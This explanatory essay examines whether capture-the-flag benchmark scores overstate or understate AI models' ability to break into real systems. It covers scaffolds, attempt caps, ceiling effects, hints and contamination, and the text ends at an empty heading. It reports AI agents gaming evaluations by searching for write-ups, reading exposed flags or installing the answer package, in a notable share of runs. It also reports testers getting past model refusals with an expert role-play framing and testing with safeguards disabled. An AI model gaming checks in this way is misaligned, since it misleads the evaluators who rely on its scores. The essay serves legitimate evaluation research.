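# Whether capture-the-flag scores overstate or understate AI's real ability to break into computer systems

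## What a capture-the-flag score measures and what people infer from it

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer security exercise in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable program or system. Students train on CTF challenges, and professional teams compete in them. Since 2023 researchers have also used them to score AI models, partly because a short program can check the submitted string against the right one, so no expert has to judge the work. Governments and AI companies then treat the scores as evidence of how well a model could break into computer systems that people depend on, although the exercise doesn't include such systems. Whether the scores overstate or understate that ability depends a good deal on how one defines it.

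### One challenge from start to finish

Here is an invented example of a common type of challenge. The task text reads, "Our parcel-tracking site runs at parcels:8080. The manager's notes contain the flag." The task also includes a folder with the site's source code, which has a dummy string in place of the flag. A server on the same small network runs the same code with the real flag in its database.

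A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers wrap it in a scaffold, software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a working loop. The agent writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a Linux machine and returns the output, and the agent writes the next command. Here the agent lists the files, opens the main one, and finds that the site pastes whatever a visitor types as a tracking number into its database query. In place of a tracking number, it sends text containing a second query that requests the notes. The server returns an error, so the agent corrects the query and gets the notes, with flag{late-parcels-7731} in the third line. It submits that string, the checker finds a match, and the agent scores 1. An agent that found the flaw but ran out of steps while fixing its query would score 0, as would an agent that never opened the file.

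Published challenges work the same way. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a website asks for several one-time passwords. The supplied files expose a username and password, and a type-checking bug lets a visitor skip the one-time passwords. *Cybench* also breaks its tasks into smaller questions to allow partial credit. In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the wrong file when asked where the bypass bug was, but still found the flag.

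Three public test sets recur in the literature. InterCode-CTF, which John Yang and colleagues introduced in *InterCode* (2023), has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. Its creators took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each task. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from New York University's annual student-run competition. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues chose them from a pool of 568 after checking that each still worked (*NYU CTF Bench*, 2024). Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions, and the fastest human team took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. Institutes and companies also keep private suites. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has one with 95 tasks in four difficulty tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A private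 suite is less likely to end up in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot rerun it.

### The choices behind a single number

In 2023 GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. A Google DeepMind team later reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and a group using a more elaborate scaffold, EnIGMA, reported 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported 81 of 85. Published scores on this one test set ranged from 29% to 95% within about a year, and better models account for only part of the difference.

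A capture-the-flag score depends partly on which challenges the testers count. Turtayev and colleagues left out fifteen tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Excluding them seems fair, but counting them as failures would have lowered the team's score to 81% and cut its lead over EnIGMA from 23 points to 9. Anthropic runs 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks for infrastructure reasons.

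The scaffold also affects scores, and not always in the same direction. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20% on Cybench, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. These are differences of only one and three tasks out of 40, so they are weak evidence. But in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) also found that performance varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how models and scaffolds were paired, in contests where each side defends its own systems while attacking the other's.

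A score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. In tests by Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4 with the same simple scaffold solved 40 of 85 tasks at pass@1 and 53 at pass@10. Laboratories use different conventions. The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists AISI's challenges at pass@1 and OpenAI's at pass@12, so the two percentages measure different quantities.

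Every test also caps each attempt, since an agent could otherwise go on forever. Zhang and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps. AISI sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ended each attempt at $3 of model use. Any cap causes some attempts to fail that would have succeeded if allowed to continue.

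Last, a model may refuse the task. Companies train their models to decline requests that look like crime, and an agent that declines scores 0 whatever its skill. Zhang and colleagues ran into refusals in early trials, so they told the agent that it was an expert taking part in a security challenge. After that, only two Claude models still refused, and rarely. Companies can also test a model without the safeguards that ship with the product. OpenAI measured the highest cyber scores of its GPT-6 Astra model this way, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out, so a member of the public using the product would get less out of the model.

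A score without these settings is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports them fairly well. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 tasks, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.

### Three things "real capability" can mean

People have drawn very different conclusions from such scores. DeepMind's researchers took their score of 24 out of 81 to suggest that models had little ability to exploit vulnerable systems. Nine months later, Turtayev and colleagues took their score to mean that models had passed the high-school level in offensive security and that earlier testers had not got the most out of them. After GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest competitions, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) wrote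 that publicly available AI "outperforms 93% of human experts" in elite contests. A careful reader will apply that claim only to contests, although few people outside the CTF world care about contests for their own sake.

What they do care about comes in at least three versions:

1. *Per-target success* is the chance that an AI agent breaks into one real target that was not chosen for its weakness. This is roughly what the head of security at a particular hospital wants to know.
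2. *Elicited capability* is what a model can do once someone has made a serious effort with tools, prompts, training and computing budget. A company deciding whether to release a model needs this, because its users will make that effort.
3. *Campaign success* is the chance that an attacker using the model breaks into at least one of many targets. A ransomware gang thinks in these terms, and so should whoever is trying to stop it.

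Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 CTF challenges, with one attempt at each and a plain scaffold, and the same agent would get into 2% of companies chosen at random. Reading the 60% score as the chance of breaking into a given company overstates that chance by a factor of thirty. But a criminal who doesn't care which company is breached could use the agent against 200 of them. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one break-in is about 98%, so the 60% score greatly understates the campaign's chance of success. The score also understates the model's elicited capability if the model would have solved 80 of the 100 challenges with a better scaffold and a larger token budget.

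The numbers are made up, but the pattern is not unusual. An *inflating factor* is a feature of a test that makes the score higher than the real ability it is meant to show, and a *deflating factor* is one that makes the score lower than what an attacker could get from the same model. A single test can easily have both, so we can't say whether CTF scores are too high or too low without specifying which ability we mean.

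Official thresholds mix different meanings of "real ability." One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to meet the condition that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. In that condition, "can" refers to elicited capability, while "hardened" and "real-world" describe targets that no CTF set contains. CTF results can help judge whether a model meets the threshold, but no score would be enough to settle it.

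### Where scores stand, and the ceiling

GPT-4's score of 40 out of 100 is now out of date. In August 2024, the best model on Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks. On the 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a single-attempt score of 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview later both scored 100%.

AISI's private suite is also nearly saturated. AISI assigns each of its narrow tasks (self-contained challenges that test one or a few skills) the time a human expert would need. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a stated reliability, such as 80%. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the suite's longest tasks. There were only six of these, rated at eight to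 twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit.

The models may still have failed some tasks in the suite. Digital Watch reports that in an earlier round of AISI's testing, average pass rates on the expert tier were 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Both sets of figures can be right, because a task that takes a person a long time isn't necessarily hard for a model. AISI notes that some tasks people do quickly are hard for models.

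Models don't score well under every setting either. Milner and colleagues ran six 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with a default scaffold and the $3 cap. The median model recovered the flag in 79% of its runs on InterCode-CTF but only 36% on Cybench. The weaker models in the group must explain some of the gap from Anthropic's 100%, and it's hard to say how much of the rest comes from the cap.

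When models do pass nearly every task, the test has a *ceiling effect*. If one model can manage tasks that take an expert 15 hours and another can manage tasks that take 100, both will score close to 100% on a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours. The score is then only a lower bound on what either model could do. AISI says that without the token cap, its success rates would be so high that it could not calculate time horizons at all. It keeps the cap so that it can still calculate them, knowing that the cap understates what the models can do.

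The ceiling has already misled people. When GPT-5.5 came out, some observers argued that it was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had presented as a leap. Epoch AI, a research group, pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer ones with room at the top, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three. Many of the tests in the original comparison had been close to their maximum, so the gap could not show. (It didn't help that some testers had used an earlier and weaker version of Mythos Preview.)

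Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of its 22 narrow challenges at least once. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in network attack simulation, up from 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85%. By those scores, the new model looks like a modest improvement. But on a harder set built from real software and hardware, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor solved 34.

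Pass/fail scoring makes a benchmark stop distinguishing between top models sooner than it has to. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) takes benchmarks from outside security with continuous raw results, such as the speed of a program, and scores the same runs on both a pass/fail and a continuous scale. Scores that left room above the reference solution could separate top models that pass/fail scoring left tied. Capture-the-flag tasks are also scored pass/fail, so an agent that finds the flag in four minutes gets the same score as one that takes four hours.

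Testers have responded by building harder tests, but models have reached top scores on some of those too. In June 2026 Epoch AI still listed ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, among the tests on which models had room to improve. By September, SecurityWeek reported, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on it, but only 39% on a version made from flaws from that summer. AISI moved on to larger cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

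Full marks don't mean that these models can break into every system. They don't show how far a model's skill extends beyond the test, or whether skill at puzzles carries over to systems that nobody built to be solved. David Slater, a co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, has agents that beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. But he told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the field was testing "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals" and was very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

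## What a puzzle guarantees that a real target does not

CTF writers usually start from the solution. In the parcel-tracking example, the writer would first decide that a visitor can slip a second query into the database, then build a website around that mistake. Developers of a real parcel-tracking site try to avoid that mistake. In *Benchmark Scores Are a False Flag*, a notice for a September 2026 webinar, the security company ProjectDiscovery asks what a test measures if its makers worked backward from an answer key.

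Working backward gives the solver seven guarantees:

1. A flaw exists.
2. An attacker can exploit it.
3. One solver can finish the task in a reasonable time.
4. The task text hints at the kind of flaw.
5. There is little irrelevant material.
6. The flag confirms success at once.
7. Nobody detects the attack or responds to it.

Each of these guarantees inflates the score as an estimate of how often an AI would break into a given real target. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), current benchmarks may overestimate what agents can do in the real world, partly for such reasons. The size of the overestimate is less clear. When researchers removed some of the guarantees, the drop ranged from almost nothing to the entire score.

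### A flaw exists, and an attacker can use it

Suppose an agent finds and exploits the planted flaw in 60% of challenges. Suppose also that only 1 in 20 real services has a flaw within the agent's reach. If someone points the agent at a service picked at random, its chance of getting in is

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03,

or 3%. The agent is no less skilled than before. The 60% was always the chance of success *given that there is something to find*, and in a CTF there always is. The cost of a success changes by the same factor of twenty. At $2 per attempt, it rises from about $3.30 to about $67, and probably further, because an agent with nothing to find may keep going until it reaches its cap.

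The 1 in 20 figure is invented. The true share depends on the agent as well as the services, since a better agent has more flaws within its reach. Models that now solve nearly every challenge can nearly always exploit flaws like those in the test, but their scores are very little help in estimating how many real services have a flaw within their reach. If that share stays at 1 in 20, an agent that exploits every such flaw gets into 5% of services.

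A CTF challenge is guaranteed to contain an exploitable flaw, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call a "presumption of guilt" in *PACEbench*. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) points out that real systems may have no such flaw.

Challenge makers also check that an attack works. For Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, an experienced penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission) solved the challenges before any model tried them. An intruder has no such assurance about a real target, where a flaw may be in code that no visitor can reach or behind a filter that blocks the attack.

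PACEbench includes three challenges in which a known flaw sits behind a web application firewall, a filter that rejects requests resembling attacks. All seven models scored zero on them, with five attempts at each. But the firewalls had no publicly known weakness, so success would have required discovering a new one. The best of those models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models do get around some defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote a malicious file after antivirus software deleted it, and quickly regained access.

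### One solver, a few hints, little clutter

A contest has to end, so its organisers put each flaw where a good contestant can reach it in time. Real applications can bury a flaw much deeper. AgentCyberRange includes 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and its makers counted how many interactions it takes to get from the start page to each vulnerable spot. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions deep and 11% of those that were six deep. (Deeper flaws may also be harder for other reasons, so depth need not explain the whole drop.)

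The task text also helps the solver. In the parcel-tracking example, it named the thing to steal, and the source code came with it. Even a category label such as "web" or "cryptography" rules out much of what an intruder would have to consider. Two teams have measured how much hints help. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 33 CTF tasks whose text gave away details such as the entry point or the attack path, and cut the text down to the network range and the instruction to get the flag. They tested the shortened version on VulnBot, an existing agent, and on their own agent, TermiAgent. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 either the address of a web application alone or the address along with the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each.

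| Agent and model | Solved with hints | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 of 33 | 8 of 33 |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 of 33 | 10 of 33 |
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 33 | 3 of 33 |
| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 33.0% of 110 flaws | 16.1% of 110 flaws |

Without hints, the agents lost between a third and 71% of their successes. GPT-5.5 lost half of its successes, so the drop was not limited to the weaker models in the first four rows. However, these hints are more generous than a bare category label, so many published scores probably reflect less of this kind of help.

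The evidence on clutter is more mixed. The most ambitious test, *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), puts 40 web challenges from six sources on one virtual machine, without telling the agents which services are there or which to attack. One agent scans the machine for network ports, and then teams of agents attack whatever it found. Each agent has a small budget and passes its notes, including its failed attempts, to the next. After three agents have failed on a port, another model can suggest a change of direction. Gemini 3 Pro found the most flags, 11 of 40, and the other five models found between 5 and 8.

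Those scores are low, but it's hard to say how much the number of targets contributed, because the team reports no scores for the same 40 challenges given one at a time. The agents also had less choosing to do than one might expect, since the software queues every port and four of the six models worked through all 40 within budget. The missing task descriptions and the spending limit on each port could explain much of the result.

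Wiz Research and Irregular ran the same ten challenges in two ways, with models from 2025. The models solved nine of the ten when pointed at one website at a time. When given only the domain that hosted all the sites, they found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between $1 and $10. The models jumped between sites and tested for surface-level issues, whereas the human tester narrowed the search after seeing something interesting.

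Mai and colleagues set up hosts with one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. With DeepSeek-V3, TermiAgent broke into 17 of 30 hosts that ran nothing else (57%) and 24 of 50 that ran seven extra services (48%). With Qwen3-30B, its success rate rose from 40% to 72%, which is hard to attribute to the extra services. TermiAgent has a library of ready-made attacks, so much of its work is done once it recognises a vulnerable service. Extra services may hinder agents without such a library more. In PACEbench, several models exploited a particular flaw when its host was alone, but none did when the same host was among others.

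### The flag settles it

An agent can use a flag to decide whether to keep going or stop. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without a flag, agents tended to report flaws that weren't there, exaggerate minor ones and struggle to tell real access from noise.

False findings waste more expert time per real flaw when real flaws are rare. Suppose the agent from the earlier example tests 1,000 services. Fifty have a flaw within its reach, and it finds 30 of them. It also wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of the other 950, so 95 of its 125 reports are false. If an expert needs two hours to check each report, confirming the 30 real flaws takes more than eight hours per flaw. In a CTF, the checker would have rejected the 95 false reports automatically.

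Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, makes the same point with a medical test that is 99% accurate. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Dolan-Gavitt's company, XBOW, deals with false positives by planting flags in real software. An agent that returns the hidden string must have broken in, and ordinary code can check the string. XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities in publicly available software this way, using similar automatic checks where a flag wouldn't work.

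An attacker on a real target often has another way to confirm success without a flag. For example, a thief can test a stolen password by logging in with it. Mai and colleagues dropped flags from their main benchmark and counted a success when the agent could run commands on the host. False findings probably hurt a company that wants a list of its weaknesses more than they hurt a thief, who mainly loses time on them.

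Agents vary considerably in how often they report flaws that don't exist. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked agents to report every flaw in three applications, for which experts had listed 108. No set-up found them all in one run. Merging three runs of an agent called Strix yielded nearly twice as many real flaws as a single run, and the reports stayed fairly accurate. PentAGI, which used the same Claude Sonnet model, produced so many false findings that its merged report scored worse than its average single run on a measure that penalises false findings heavily.

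*Patch2Vuln* (2026) is more encouraging. It had an agent compare old and new versions of programs to work out which vulnerability an update had fixed. The test included five updates that fixed no vulnerability, and the agent correctly declined to name one each time. But in two of the five the program files were identical, so only three could really have fooled it.

### Nobody is watching

In an ordinary CTF, an agent doesn't have to avoid detection. It can try hundreds of passwords or send the same broken request repeatedly, and it only uses up its own budget. A real server might block the agent, or a person might read the logs and disconnect the machine.

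Some of the networks in AgentCyberRange contain honeypots, decoy services that exist to expose intruders, and some have a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. The agents repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs. But the scores measure how many hosts an agent compromised, not how many runs a competent human defender would have cut short. That number would also depend on whether anyone reads the warnings, which surely differs between a bank and a dental practice. Of the seven guarantees, this one's effect on scores is the hardest to estimate.

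### Where the runs stall

A pass/fail score doesn't show which part of an attack the agent failed at. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used published solutions to split ten challenges into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold. Ten fairly cheap models each tried every challenge three times, with up to 60 steps per run. One language model summarised the logs and another awarded the checkpoints, after the researchers had confirmed that this automated marking agreed well with human markers.

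GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and no other model exceeded 22%. Most progress came in the first 20 steps. After that, agents repeated commands that had already failed or started over. Some agents got in as an ordinary user and then searched for the flag without trying to gain administrator rights. The models did worst on a challenge that required guessing the names of hidden directories and better on ones that followed a familiar path from a website to control of the machine.

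Pass/fail scoring would give most of these runs no credit. That would somewhat understate AI's real ability, because an ordinary user's account may be enough for a thief.

ProjectDiscovery's own test suggests that agents fail in different places. *Watching Agents Work* describes how Koyalwar ran open models and Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 on a suite called Argus. According to Cyber Security News, Argus has 60 web applications, and its makers rate 2 as easy, 27 as medium and 31 as hard. Koyalwar discarded six that were broken. The agents got no source code or hints, only a short prompt that told them, in effect, to hack the website.

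The open models together solved 52 of the 54 targets, and the Anthropic models together solved 48. The best single model, Kimi K3, solved 45 for about $24 in total, though it got some of those flags without a real attack, so 45 is slightly too high. Koyalwar didn't run a version with hints, but hints could have added at most nine targets to Kimi K3's score. Removing them evidently doesn't severely lower a strong model's score on targets of this size.

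Koyalwar then read all 54 failed runs by hand. The model had failed to discover the flaw in only one of them. In 46, it had attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because one character was badly encoded, and another read the correct server name in a file and then sent 24 requests to the wrong server.

This seems to contradict AgentCyberRange, where agents failed on web applications mainly because they didn't explore enough. The difference in models may explain some of this, but the size of the targets probably matters more. A challenge website has a limited number of pages, and the solver knows that one of them is vulnerable, so a model that guesses well will soon find it. A full-sized application has far more places to look. If target size is the main reason, Koyalwar's result is good evidence that models can recognise a flaw in front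 of them, but weaker evidence that they could find one in a large company's systems.

### When the puzzle is the harder target

The differences so far make CTF scores look much too high, but puzzle makers also remove things that would help an intruder. When XBOW prepared real software for its agents, Dolan-Gavitt had to change the default passwords, because otherwise many of the "solves" were agents logging in as the administrator. Dolan-Gavitt also advises closing unnecessary ports, since models are good at exploiting what is behind them. Testers are right to block these routes, because they would spoil the exercise, but real organisations sometimes leave them open, reuse passwords and run software that nobody has patched for years.

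A real system can have a very simple way in, but an AI agent may not think to try it. In an incident Wiz described, an intruder had found the login page of a message-handling program on a company's server, where the username and password were both "guest." Inside were the keys to the company's cloud account. An AI agent that Wiz assigned to the case missed this route. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, looking for something much more sophisticated in three directories that the investigators had given it. A human, who had the advantage of having watched the agent fail, then searched a longer list of addresses and got in within about five minutes.

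Competition challenges also have to be hard enough to separate expert teams, whereas an intruder can use a published flaw in old software, often with working attack code that is already available. Mai and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. TermiAgent, an AI agent with a library of attacks, solved 10 of 33 CTF tasks (30%) with hints when it used Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a good home computer. Without hints, it broke into 131 of 230 hosts (57%) running real software with documented flaws. It also did better on the real software than on the CTF tasks with each of the other three models tested in both settings. VulnBot, which has no such library, did worse on the real software. An unpatched server can therefore be easier than a puzzle for an attacker with the right tools.

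A flag also counts only one outcome, whereas a real application may have several flaws an intruder could choose from. One of Conde and colleagues' three applications came from a CTF-style benchmark, and the experts found 20 vulnerabilities in it.

Weak passwords and old software raise the share of services with a flaw within reach. If they triple it, from 1 in 20 to 3 in 20, the agent in the example gets into 9% of services instead of 3%, still far below its CTF score of 60%. Even an agent that never missed a flaw would match that score only if 60% of services had one.

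A hospital, however, runs more than one service. If it exposes 20 and the agent has an independent 9% chance of breaking into each, its chance of getting into at least one is about 85%. At 3% each, it is 46%. The real figures would be lower because the same staff maintain all 20 services, so their mistakes will tend to cluster. Getting into one service also doesn't give the agent control of the hospital's systems. But the CTF score could still understate the agent's chance of getting into at least one service, even though it greatly overstates its chance against any particular one.

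## Memorised answers, looked-up solutions and unearned flags

So far, every captured flag has counted as a break-in. But the checker only compares two strings, so an agent scores 1 for the right flag however it got it. In the parcel-tracking example, an agent could submit flag{late-parcels-7731} without attacking the database in three ways:

- *Recall:* someone posted the solution online years ago, the post ended up in the model's training data, and the model remembers the flag.
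- *Lookup:* the agent searches the web during the test and finds the post.
- *Exposure:* the challenge writer forgot to put the dummy string in the source folder, and the agent reads the real flag there.

A correct flag without a demonstrated attack is a *shortcut solve*. The remedy depends on how the model got the flag. Cutting off the internet stops lookup but not recall. Writing new challenges stops recall, and stops lookup until somebody publishes the answers. Neither remedy helps if the model can read the flag in a file.

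Recall depends on *contamination*, the presence of a test's challenges or solutions in a model's training data. It is much harder to spot when the model recalls only the weak point, such as the tracking-number box, and not the flag. The model then carries out a real attack, and its log looks just like that of an agent that found the flaw itself.

### Old challenges against new ones

One way to check for recall is to give the same agents challenges too new to be in their training data. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, did this by entering agents in live competitions. Separate accounts for six agents would clutter the public scoreboard, but on a shared account each agent would see which challenges the others had solved. The team therefore put a program between the agents and the competition. The program kept a separate record for each agent and passed on only the first correct flag for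 each challenge.

The six agents were three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each run in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each agent had three attempts at each challenge, at about $3 an attempt. The agents entered five competitions in July and August 2025, and also tried 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023.

On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the reused challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. All six did better on the reused challenges, by factors of 2.0 to 2.8. The models' training data ran to 2024 or later, and many of the reused challenges had public solutions by then, so memorised solutions could plausibly explain the gap.

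The live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, weights each event based on participation, results and votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6, and the old ones 31.6. Lee and colleagues consider the two sets broadly comparable but acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination. The live sample was small. The percentages fit a total of 176 live challenges, which would mean that the best agent solved 17 and the others between 9 and 12. The models were old, and newer ones might rely on memory more or less.

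A second experiment tried to stop the models from using recall. The team reran D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the old challenges, adding the instruction "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%). The same two agents averaged 5.4% on the live challenges. If the instruction removed recall and nothing else, recall explains about half of the gap between scores on the old and live challenges.

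That assumption is doubtful, because a model can't forget on request, and read literally, the instruction also forbids the general security knowledge that any solver needs. Some of the fourteen lost solves may have been legitimate, and chance could account for a few more. I read the factor of two as a rough upper limit on what recall added for these models, since harder live challenges probably explain part of it.

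### Looking up the answer

Lee and colleagues also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the old challenges. Its score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves across three models and 180 challenges. The team found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a published write-up, so lookup could account for the entire gain of 62 solves. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contained the answers, and printed the flag.

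The agent's instructions for at least one category of challenge required a web search as the first step, and the example plan included looking for "techniques and solutions." Human contestants search the web too, but during a live competition they won't find a write-up of the challenge they are solving. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much lookup can add to a score than of how often agents look up solutions unasked.

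AI agents cheat fairly often on these challenges. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web tools and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, with no instructions about cheating. Of the 210 successful runs, 78 (37.1%) showed signs of cheating, such as searching for a write-up or looking for the flag on the agent's own test machine. The only model that never tried to cheat solved no challenges. GPT-5.4 captured ten flags, eight of them with signs of cheating.

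Earlier estimates were far lower. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. CAISI identified four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by the older o3. Part of the difference arises because CAISI counted runs in which a lookup produced the answer, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted every successful run in which the agent tried to look up the answer, even if the search found nothing and the agent then solved the challenge honestly.

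AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. The rates ran from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has made it into those results, so a high rate of attempts doesn't necessarily mean an inflated score.

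To measure how much cheating had added to the models' scores, Kouremetis and colleagues repeated their test with two different instructions against it. One simply prohibited looking up solutions or reading the flag from the test's own files. The other listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instruction | Flags captured | No sign of cheating | Signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
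| None | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Plain rule (21 models) | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Threat of failure | 185 | 174 | 11 |

When the models mostly stopped cheating, their clean solves rose from 132 to 174, so many models had evidently looked up answers that they could have worked out. By this measure, cheating raised the total by about a fifth (210 instead of 174). Throwing out the 78 tainted flags would suggest that it raised the total by more than half (210 instead of 132).

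Even 174 is an imperfect baseline. The threat may have deterred some models from taking legitimate steps. Claude Opus 4.8 had 20 clean solves under the plain rule and 14 under the threat. But the clean solves may include remembered answers, because a model that remembers a solution doesn't need to search for it.

### How to tell whether an agent earned its flag

Milner and colleagues built a tool called CTF-ABACUS to work out where each flag came from. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench and two other sets, CTFTiny and a collection from the training platform Hack The Box. It processes a run as follows:

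1. Software arranges the agent's actions, and the response to each, in order of time.
2. A language model labels each action with a technique and a stage of a standard penetration test, such as gathering information or exploiting a flaw.
3. Software finds where the flag first appears: in a response from the test environment, in an outside source or in the agent's own reasoning.
4. A language model identifies the first action, if any, that really exploited the target.
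5. If the flag came from the target after that action, the solve is genuine. If the flag came from the target without such an action, the agent hasn't demonstrated an attack. When the flag appears only in the agent's reasoning, a person decides whether the agent worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

The team used Claude and GPT as judges, in case either was biased towards models from its own company. Security researchers also re-judged 92 cases without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with the tool on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the flags without a demonstrated attack.

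The team also tried a simpler, cheaper method, which looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the genuine solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it barely distinguished the two. A command that prints the readable text inside a program can be sensible analysis in one challenge but reveal the flag by luck in another.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Of these, 72.9% came from a demonstrated attack, and the agent worked out another 10.9% by reasoning that a person then verified. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support. The share with a demonstrated attack ranged from 62% on the Cybench test set to 87% on CTFTiny.

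Exposure accounted for 151 of the unsupported flags, while recall and lookup together accounted for 17. People classified nine flags as remembered. That is a lower limit on the flags that owed something to memory, because CTF-ABACUS can only detect recall of the flag itself. If a model remembers the method and carries it out against the target, the solve counts as genuine. This could explain why recall looked like a serious problem in *CTFusion* but accounted for few flags here.

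Two of the shortcut solves began with a broken test. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed to run, called the challenge "well-known," and produced the flag from its own reasoning. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found a write-up containing the flag in the organisers' public code repository. Neither model earned its point, but a score of zero would also have been misleading, because neither had a chance to attempt the challenge.

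When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a demonstrated attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they must be points to fit its other results. The agents recovered flags in about 76% of usable runs, and removing 27.1% of those flags lowers the average score by about 21 points.

That strict rule also excludes flags that agents worked out by reasoning, which seems too harsh, since an agent that breaks a cipher by reasoning has still broken it. On one reverse-engineering task, all six models got the flag this way. If those answers count, the average fall is about 12 points.

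### Why it matters if the order changes

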